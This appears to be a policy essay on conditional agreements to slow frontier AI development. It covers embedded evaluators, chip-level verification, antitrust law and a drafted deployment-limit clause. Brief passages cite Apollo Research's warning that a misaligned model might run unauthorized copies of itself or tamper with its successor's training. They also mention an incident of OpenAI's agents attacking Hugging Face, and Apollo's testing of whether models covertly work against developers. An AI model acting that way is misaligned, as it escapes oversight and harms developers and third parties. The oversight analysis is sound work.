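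Using AI to build AI already speeds up development considerably. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but called this figure very uncertain. A limit on releases would not restrict the use of AI to build AI.

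Some of the danger also arises before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, points out that a misaligned model might run unauthorized copies of itself inside the company developing it, or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

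A release limit would still slow the race somewhat, because sales to customers help pay for the chips. This matters more for a company that depends on revenue from its AI products than for one like Google, which has other income. But a short limit would cost either company little, so the agreement would probably have to cover internal use as well, and someone would then have to inspect how the companies use their models internally.

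### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have made the most progress with the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September 2026. These are outsiders with employee-like access to a company. He called them the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He wanted them to report incidents, check whether companies keep their safety commitments, and examine how companies train their models as well as the finished products.

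Anthropic started with METR. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive this access, and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove some information.

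Other companies made a looser commitment in a voluntary accord of September 29, promising to work with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

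On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Two of them have published their terms in some detail, Apollo in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator and company | Time inside | Subject | Main limit on publication |
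|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

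In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but safety researchers told NPR that the program falls far short of this. Transluce said its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four partners seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the program but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

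The ban on publishing results about internal models is a particular problem for a conditional commitment. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but rivals will learn only about models that OpenAI has released. If the developers had agreed to limit releases, rivals would most need to know about the unreleased models.

An earlier exercise shows how much the terms matter. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that any company could leave silently until it approved the use of its information. METR also left out some unflattering claims and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, partly because its work depends on good relations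 with them.

These terms were reasonable for a pilot that companies joined voluntarily, but they would not work for checking a mutual promise. If one developer shut out the evaluators, its rivals would need to hear about it that day. They would also need the comparisons that METR avoided.

Still, outside reviewers catch problems that a company misses in its own reports. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

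Evaluators are also slow. METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and published on November 5, so a change in the first week might have taken 12 weeks to become public. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw, but it would lengthen the delay, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model determines whether restraint can last. An evaluator with permanent access could warn rivals within days if the agreement allowed it.

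### Training runs, data centers and chips

Governments have also required developers to report large training runs. A 2023 executive order by President Joe Biden required American developers to report runs that used more than 10^26 calculations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching it or learning that they will.

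If the regulator shared such reports, the other parties could learn of a large training run early, perhaps before it finished. But a developer could lie or split the work into smaller runs. Better methods can also produce a stronger model with the same amount of computing, and a report on training doesn't cover how the company uses the model afterward. Embedded evaluators could check some of this against the company's records. METR's team saw Anthropic's internal data on the computing it used for training.

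Monitoring data centers would show how much computing a developer has. Data centers are large and use a lot of electricity, so satellites and power companies can often detect one months before it opens. It is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing. A data center that stopped serving customers and began helping researchers build the next model would look about the same, and its owner could make the switch within hours.

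In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a more ambitious system for the British research agency ARIA. Each powerful AI chip would carry a second processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip had done and commit it to rules for what it would do in future. An inspector might then learn, without seeing the model, whether a group of chips had taken part in a forbidden training run. In principle, the answer could come almost immediately.

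This was still a proposal in April 2025. It would require a new chip and an international body to approve the chip's design, watch the factories, and keep a registry of chip plants, powerful chips and data centers. Intelligence agencies would search for anything missing from the registry. Aarne and Petrie think governments could set up a basic version fairly quickly but would need longer to reach a high degree of assurance.

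Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart about one finished device in 1,000 to look for tampering. If a factory slipped 1,000 compromised devices into its output, this would catch at least one about 63% of the time. A cheater would need many compromised chips to break a rule on large training runs, but perhaps only one to smuggle out a finished model. Older chips without the second processor would need separate tracking, and small groups of unregistered chips would probably escape altogether. Aarne and Petrie expect the system could still govern the most powerful models, because training them takes so many chips. That seems less certain once a model is finished, because running it takes far fewer chips than training it.

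### Who decides when the parties disagree

The Netherlands could count CFE ratifications without making a judgment. But disputes over compliance went to the Joint Consultative Group, which could decide only by consensus, so a state accused of cheating could block any finding against it. If talks failed, other states whose supreme interests were at risk could withdraw with 150 days' notice.

AI developers would have the same difficulty. If each company judges for itself whether the others are complying, one that wants to leave can usually find a violation somewhere. If all of them must agree that there was a violation, the violator can veto the finding. They could appoint an outside judge, but nobody has that role yet. Trump has said he is considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, without naming its members. At OpenAI, Transluce can take disputes over access first to the company's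 executives and then to the foundation board's safety committee. That may help Transluce, but a competitor would be unlikely to accept the process as neutral.

The parties would also have to decide whether the limit still applies while an accusation of cheating is unresolved. If it does, a party that is cheating benefits for as long as the dispute lasts, but if an accusation is enough to suspend the limit, any party can escape it by accusing another.

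Even honest judges may be unable to tell whether a party has crossed a threshold. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's scores on a capabilities index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny reports that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. If Anthropic had promised to improve its models no more than 1.5 times as fast as before, METR could not have told with confidence whether it was complying.

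The uncertainty already affects Anthropic's commitments to delay, which depend partly on whether AI has helped double the pace of progress. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had not doubled the speed of its research. In a private version of its report, however, the company called it plausible that this had happened, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The indicator may not measure exactly what the policy means by progress, but a rival waiting for these commitments to bind Anthropic would have learned much more from the private report than from the public one.

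### What companies will let others see

The evidence that would best reassure a rival can also help it catch up. Anthropic told METR that its deletions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". It also withholds details that criminals or spies could use. Every additional person with access makes theft somewhat more likely, so OpenAI has to approve each Transluce employee who works on its premises. This precaution is sensible, but it also gives OpenAI some say over who inspects it.

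An evaluator could read everything and publish only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether the company had trained a model above the limit. Anthropic let METR freely share its main conclusions about risk, but removed most of the best evidence for them. Rivals would have to trust the evaluator's judgment, which is easier for a factual question with a clear answer than for an opinion about whether a model is safe. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which may help because it could apply the same standard to each.

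An American nonprofit is unlikely to be acceptable to both the United States and China. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline would carry only what each government chooses to report.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side make its own version of the processor that monitors an AI chip. Both versions would check the same activity, and the device would lock if their results differed, so neither side would have to trust the other's processor. Both sides would still need to trust the casing around the part that compares the results. For this, Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several casings inside one another, each made by a different side.

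## Who has to join, and who can make the promise binding

Even perfect inspections would show only what the members of an agreement are doing. A conditional limit also depends on whether its trigger lists the parties that matter, and whether somebody can make them keep their promises afterward.

### Developers outside the agreement

A company outside the agreement matters if it could release a model above the agreed limit while the limit lasts. In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pushed back against coordinating a slowdown while other leading executives were endorsing one, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). If the trigger requires Meta's signature, Zuckerberg can block the agreement, but if it doesn't, Meta can stay out and win customers while the others wait.

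No list of signatories can include a company that doesn't exist yet. The CFE treaty had a similar gap once NATO admitted countries that weren't party to the treaty. Drafters could release every signatory from the agreement as soon as any developer, signatory or not, exceeded the limit. That would protect the signatories, but it would also let one newcomer end the agreement.

Deployment limits are harder to apply to models that anyone can download, including many of the Chinese ones. When a limit takes effect, a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but nobody can withdraw one that thousands of people have already copied. Any of those people can also retrain the model or strip out its safeguards. A limit on these models therefore has to apply before they are published.

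American companies also want to keep downloadable models legal. Days before the employees' letter of July 2026, nearly every major technology company signed a different letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. A company could support both letters, since a limit might cover only the most capable models. But if downloadable models are some months behind the leading models and keep improving, they will reach any fixed limit months later.

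Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps the followers keep up. It is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competitors. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing it on an industrial scale. It is unclear how much the companies gain. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one unnamed American official calls distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that frontier developers have channels for reporting such copying to a government agency.

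A deployment limit also hinders distillation, because outsiders cannot train on the answers of a model that its owner has withheld. If copying matters as much as the American official thinks, withholding the best American models would slow the companies trying to catch up. It would have less effect on a developer with strong research of its own, and none on a spy who stole the model itself.

### Would American restraint hand over the lead?

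The main argument against a limit among American companies alone is that their lead is small. Amodei himself notes that they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). If a limit delayed each new generation of American models by 60 to 90 days and Chinese developers did not slow down, a six-month lead would disappear after two or three generations, and a 12-month lead after about four to six.

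If the American companies paused alone, they might not be able to catch up after resuming. AI now does much of the work of building AI, so whoever gets in front could pull further ahead. The pause also wouldn't have made anyone safer if the first extremely powerful systems then came from developers whose safeguards foreigners could not inspect. And if the Chinese government saw its rivals slowing down regardless of what it did, it would have little reason to accept a limit of its own. Roussel and colleagues' model of two states includes this outcome, in which the leader pauses and the weaker state races.

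Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and lists the three bills on control of advanced chips that Amodei wants Congress to pass with the annual defense bill: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

The US government tightened these controls on November 19, 2026, when a rule took effect that, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been using data centers abroad to run Nvidia's chips without importing them. The Business Times reports that if Moonshot loses this access completely, it expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more.

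On that estimate, the chip rule would delay Moonshot by about six months per generation, longer than the 60 to 90 days the Americans would lose in the example above. But the estimate comes from unnamed sources and describes one company in the worst case. Chip controls probably leave room for a short or moderate slowdown. They do less to address worries about a limit with no end date, because Chinese companies would have time to find other chips or learn to need fewer.

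Export controls may also make China less willing to join. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". The Chinese government could easily see a proposed limit as another way to keep the country behind. An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai agrees that both countries would have to take part in a slowdown, but describes Anthropic's safety campaign as a narrative that strengthens the company's market position. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for a limit that inspectors can check, but Amodei's wording seems to rule that out.

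### What the two governments have agreed

The talks between the two governments have not come near such a trade. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (both are in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

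The only things in writing are a plan to keep talking and a way to report accidents. Neither restricts what a company may train or release, so an American developer could not make its own promise conditional on either.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that in September Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, was the most feasible. Testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that develops improved versions of itself would be harder still.

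Amodei argued that such a speed limit "gives up relatively little strategic advantage", and compared it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country with its deterrent. This is a good argument for a limit that both countries accept, but it gives little support to one that only American companies accept, because a country's generals would have judged a missile treaty very differently if it had bound only their side.

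### What a promise can be written into

If the right parties did want to join, the strength of their promise would depend partly on its legal form.

| Form | Who can change or end it | Whom it covers | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | That company | Mainly a loss of reputation |
| Contract between companies | The signatories together | The signatories | A court can award damages, unless the contract is illegal |
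| National law | The legislature | Every company in the country that meets the law's definition | Fines, or an order to stop |
| Treaty | Its parties together, though most treaties let one state leave after notice | States, which must then regulate their own companies | Protests, retaliation or withdrawal by other states |

Anthropic revised its policy three times between February and July 2026, so a rival can't rely on a company's policy for long. A treaty is the only form of commitment that can include China, but it takes years, and its parties can withdraw, as Russia did from the CFE treaty.

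A small group of companies could write inspections and fixed penalties into a contract, so a contract seems like the natural choice for them, but competition law may forbid it.

### Rivals who agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without considering the justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause has the same form.

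Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a benefit. An American association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might be more generous to AI companies, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. Felstead doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this in court.

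Felstead applies this law to the pauses that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. A company that pauses on its own runs little risk, because a case under Section 1 requires an agreement. A formal agreement between the companies carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

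The terms that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for defection, would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. A common text signed by every developer would be especially useful evidence. The governments of 1990 did not face this risk, so they could state their conditions plainly.

It's less clear how a court would treat conditional offers made in public. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. One such statement is not an agreement, but if several rivals replied with matching statements and then all slowed down, a plaintiff could argue that their public exchange amounted to one.

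Nine days after Amodei's September essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a lawsuit on similar grounds, claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. The lawsuit is only an accusation, but it shows that the risk is more than theoretical. Plaintiffs who win such cases can collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

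No exemption from these rules covers a coordinated slowdown. AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad one, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline suggests that the administration suspects them of trying to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned the sincerity of companies that seek both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to address safety.

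For the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust experts considered whether rivals who slow their products for safety need special protection. The most common answer was that they need no exemption but would benefit from official guidance. Several panelists suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One of them warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought existing law would have trouble with a slowdown, because agencies and courts would have to weigh lost competition against benefits of a different kind.

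Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). That is plausible for shared tests and technical standards. Agreeing to withhold products is a much bigger step, and a letter from the Justice Department would not prevent a state or a customer from suing. The department and the FTC have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead wants any new guidelines to explain when a pause would qualify for the rule of reason. Developers would not be conspiring if a law required them to stop at specified thresholds, and Felstead thinks such a law would be the cleanest solution.

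### The White House accord

The leading American companies have signed one document together. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new official term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The text fills a single page and asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

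1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

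None of these terms limits how quickly a company may train or release models, and none is conditional on the other signatories doing their part. The text says that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the companies accepted them regardless of whether that happens.

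The accord therefore took effect without waiting for a holdout, but it could do so because it committed the companies to little. It creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets the companies decide how much oversight they need. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

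For a conditional limit, the regular meetings may be more useful than the controls. Germany eventually got the troop limits it wanted from the other CFE states through a similar forum. The six companies could use their meetings to agree on how to measure capability, but their lawyers would presumably stop them from agreeing that nobody may release a model before a certain date.

### Amodei's outline for a law

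Congress could remove the legal problem by imposing the limit itself. Amodei wrote on November 30 that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). OpenAI had made a similar argument in June, that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Anthropic had already proposed in June that the government be able to block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Amodei's November outline goes further. It covers only companies at or near the frontier and, in Parekh's summary, has five elements:

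- Developers assess the risks whenever a frontier model begins training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers examine models, with the power to block internal training as well as releases.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
- A company waits before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Above set levels of capability, a company may not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security have improved to match.

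Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. This rule would slow the private race that a limit on deployment alone leaves open. It would also apply to a company founded after the law passed, once that company approached the frontier.

Amodei wants the law to set a minimum. States could go further in most areas, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

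Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable, though safety and security work can continue. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The release pause limits deployment and does not depend on what rivals do. Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

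The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90 days to commercial pressure. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström harshly criticizes the shorter figure. He imagines six more generations of Claude after AI begins to improve itself. Over those six, waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days to about 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be smaller either way, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

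Sacks called the outline regulatory capture for two reasons. He argued that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but a startup could not, and that they suit a company with a single family of models but not the many small custom models that businesses are adopting. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted a similar accusation, that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

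Limiting the law to frontier companies answers much of this objection, since it would exempt most startups and custom models. The objection is stronger for a new company trying to reach the frontier, which would have to pay for audits and evaluators before it had its rivals' revenue. Congress might also extend the rules to smaller models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about those too, especially ones people can download and customize.

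The waiting period seems to favor challengers, at least if the law applies it only to models that advance the whole field. Companies behind the leader could use the two or three months to catch up, as they could under Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead. An incumbent that wanted to protect its position would be more likely to ask for the audits.

Congress has not acted. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's warnings were meeting political intransigence in Washington, and VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay. His second got a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). The government does seem to have the means to act. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy plans, thinks it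 could already require American companies to pace frontier development, with essentially no further preparation.

If Congress passed such a law, American developers would have much less need for conditional promises to one another, because the law would bind them all at once. They would still face competitors in China that the law did not bind.

### An international halt

Häggström thinks slowing the AI race is not enough. He compares the race to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver who knows the edge is close should stop the car. Others have drafted international agreements that would forbid developers from building superintelligence until they can do so safely.

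These proposals usually begin with the United States and China. Governments would cap the size of training runs, track advanced chips and inspect how their owners use them. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation, but the group now suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be good to start with domestic regulation. An American law would at least show China that the United States was willing to restrain its own companies, but it would also leave the United States with less to offer in exchange for Chinese restraint.

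A halt that starts with two countries can take effect without waiting for others to join. If it required every state able to build a large data center, any one of them could block it, as India did with the nuclear test ban. But a halt covering only two countries would give companies a reason to move elsewhere, so its members would need a way to bring in the other states.

The most obvious way for members to press other countries to join would be to refuse to sell them advanced chips or rent them computing power until they did. Countries that joined would keep access to existing AI systems. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out expensive. This would work best on states that depend on imported chips, and less well on a state that could make its own or train strong models with fewer.

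Some advocates would go beyond trade and let members sabotage or even attack facilities that continued forbidden work. The threat might deter a small country, but against a nuclear power it would be either hard to believe or extremely dangerous, so it could not replace an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

A much weaker proposal has more support from the industry. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Hassabis has endorsed it. Because every developer already says it intends to keep its systems under control, governments could sign such a pact fairly easily, but a rival would learn little from a signature.

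Supporters of a full halt admit that the world would forgo useful AI, industry and investors would lose money, inspections might leak secrets, and the United States would give up its lead. Some governments might also use the new controls to increase their power at home. The supporters accept these drawbacks because they think racing toward superintelligence is worse. A government that considers the danger small would not accept them. As with the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the more optimistic side would determine whether an agreement could last.

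## A deployment limit drafted on the German model, and tested

An agreement among American developers would be much smaller than an international halt and easier to draft. The clause below is illustrative, and no developer has proposed it. Like Germany's statement in the *Two-Plus-Four Treaty on Germany* (1990), it has a limit, an event that starts the obligation and a period for carrying it out. Germany's statement provided for neither a judge nor an exit, so paragraphs 4 and 5 add them. A, B, C and D stand for four leading developers.

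> *Illustrative clause*
>
> 1. *Limit.* Developer A will not release any model that can break into the agreed test network without human help, unless the panel has certified that its safeguards stop users from turning it against other people's computers. "Release" includes selling access and offering the model for download.
> 2. *Start.* This undertaking takes effect 30 days after the last of A, B, C and D has signed the same undertaking or come under a law with an equivalent limit.
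> 3. *Timetable.* Within 60 days of that date, A will withdraw any model above the limit that it released earlier, or have it certified.
> 4. *Judge.* A panel of three decides by majority, within 14 days, whether a model is above the limit, whether its safeguards are good enough and whether a developer has broken this undertaking.
> 5. *Way out.* A may leave on 90 days' notice.

The limit is easy to apply because a model either passes or fails, but it is narrow, so a model that could help design a biological weapon might still stay below it. The panel would also have to certify one exact version of each model. Alaga and Schuett point out that the version of GPT-4 that outsiders audited differed from the one OpenAI released, and they suggest comparing digital fingerprints of the audited and released files.

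All four developers would sign the same text with only the names changed, so their promises would start on the same day. A law could replace some of the signatures, but giving the White House accord legal force would not be enough, because the accord does not limit releases.

Choosing the judge is harder. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. To meet this objection, the developers could choose one member of the panel and the US government another, and those two members could choose the third.

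The clause also assumes that Congress has made such agreements legal. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the four consumers who sued in September over an alleged slowdown agreement based their complaint on the companies' public statements. A signed text would give such plaintiffs more evidence.

### A rival speeds up before the start date

Suppose A, B and C sign in January and D says it will sign in May. D uses the time to finish a model above the limit and releases it in April, without breaking any promise. Paragraph 3 reduces this advantage by requiring D to withdraw the model or have it certified within 90 days of signing. But D keeps what it learned from building the model, and if it offered the model for download, it can't take back the copies.

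An interim freeze would help. Each developer would follow the limit from the day it signed, for up to 90 days, while waiting for the others. The CFE states did something similar when they promised not to raise their authorized troop numbers during the follow-on talks.

Whoever signs first would then be holding back alone, which a conditional promise is supposed to prevent. D could also avoid the freeze by signing late. If the freeze began only with the third signature, no developer would be holding back alone, but D would still be free of it for up to 90 days. It would be simpler for all four to sign on the same day, if they can agree on one.

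### One named developer refuses to sign

If D refuses, the limit never starts, and A, B and C can keep releasing models while truthfully saying that they were willing to accept it. Anthropic likewise said in June 2026 that a joint pause would hold only if the leading labs took part, according to Scientific American. Requiring everyone to join can serve as an excuse, but there is also a safety reason for it, because one developer outside the agreement might be enough to cause severe harm.

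With a partial threshold, the limit would start once any three of the four had signed. D would lose its veto but would have more reason to refuse, because the limit would bind its three rivals and D could take their customers. Under the original wording, D's refusal leaves those rivals free to release what they like.

One compromise is for a milder rule, such as a 60-day delay before releasing any model above the limit, to take effect after three signatures, and the full limit after the fourth. D would then gain a lead of about 60 days on each model by staying out. Protection would be weaker, since an uncertified model could go on sale after 60 days.

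The three members might also want to punish D, for example by refusing to do business with it. Because of American antitrust law, Alaga and Schuett advise against retaliating against outsiders, so any pressure on D would have to come from governments or customers.

### An outsider gives away a comparable model

If E, a company the clause does not name, publishes a model above the limit for anyone to download, the four members are still bound. Their restraint still has some value if their own models are much stronger than E's, but it no longer keeps the basic ability to break into networks away from the public. A member that wants to respond has to give 90 days' notice.

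An expiry date makes sense here because outsiders will probably catch up whatever the members do. If downloadable models are six months behind, a six-month limit gives software makers time to fix the flaws those models could exploit. After that, a limit at the same level protects very little. The clause could therefore expire after six months unless the members renewed it, perhaps at a higher level.

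With an end date, every developer also knows when to have its best model ready, and each renewal is a chance to bargain. Aarne and Petrie discuss the bargaining problem for AI chips that would lock unless governments approved new rules for them. If every government had to approve, any of them could demand concessions, so Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some fraction of the governments extend the old rules. Under the limit drafted here, three of the four developers could extend it for three months. The fourth would then be bound for longer than it had agreed to, unless it gave notice.

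E might also catch up well before the expiry date. The panel could be allowed to raise the limit to the level of E's model if that happens, so that members could match E but not exceed it. However, the least careful outsider would then set the limit for everyone.

### A member races in private

B withholds its new model, as it promised, but uses it to build the next one. The panel finds no violation. When the limit ends, B releases a model two generations ahead of its last public one. Alaga and Schuett warned in 2023 that if developers kept improving their methods during a pause, the end of the pause could bring a sudden leap. They thought a pause should slow research on new capabilities as well as deployment.

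Developers might not accept that at the outset, but they could agree to staged steps. The release limit would come first. After three months without a violation, each member would also have to wait before using a new model above the limit to build its successor. A limit on training could follow. Rivals do sometimes match small steps. ABC News reports that when Amodei committed Anthropic to letting in outside evaluators, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. However, OpenAI's evaluators then got less access than his statement suggested, and admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying its research.

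The main drawback is that private developers keep racing during the first stage, and one that expects the second stage might race even harder before it begins. The later stages must also separate safety research from other research, although the two overlap. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it both safer and more capable. Allowing such work gives developers a loophole, but forbidding it deprives the members of much of the benefit of slowing down.

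A lighter measure could be modelled on the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (CFE). Under that treaty, a state that reported unusually high numbers of certain weapons in more than two successive yearly exchanges had to explain why, if another state asked. AI developers could similarly report each month how much computing power they use for internal research, and explain any sharp rise to the panel. An explanation wouldn't stop B, but it could warn the others months before the limit ended.

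### A member quits after the limit has started

D gives notice six months after the start and is free 90 days later. Like Genscher's statement, the clause has no rule for what happens to the other parties when one leaves. Read literally, A, B and C are still bound, because the condition in paragraph 2 has been met and D's departure doesn't undo that.

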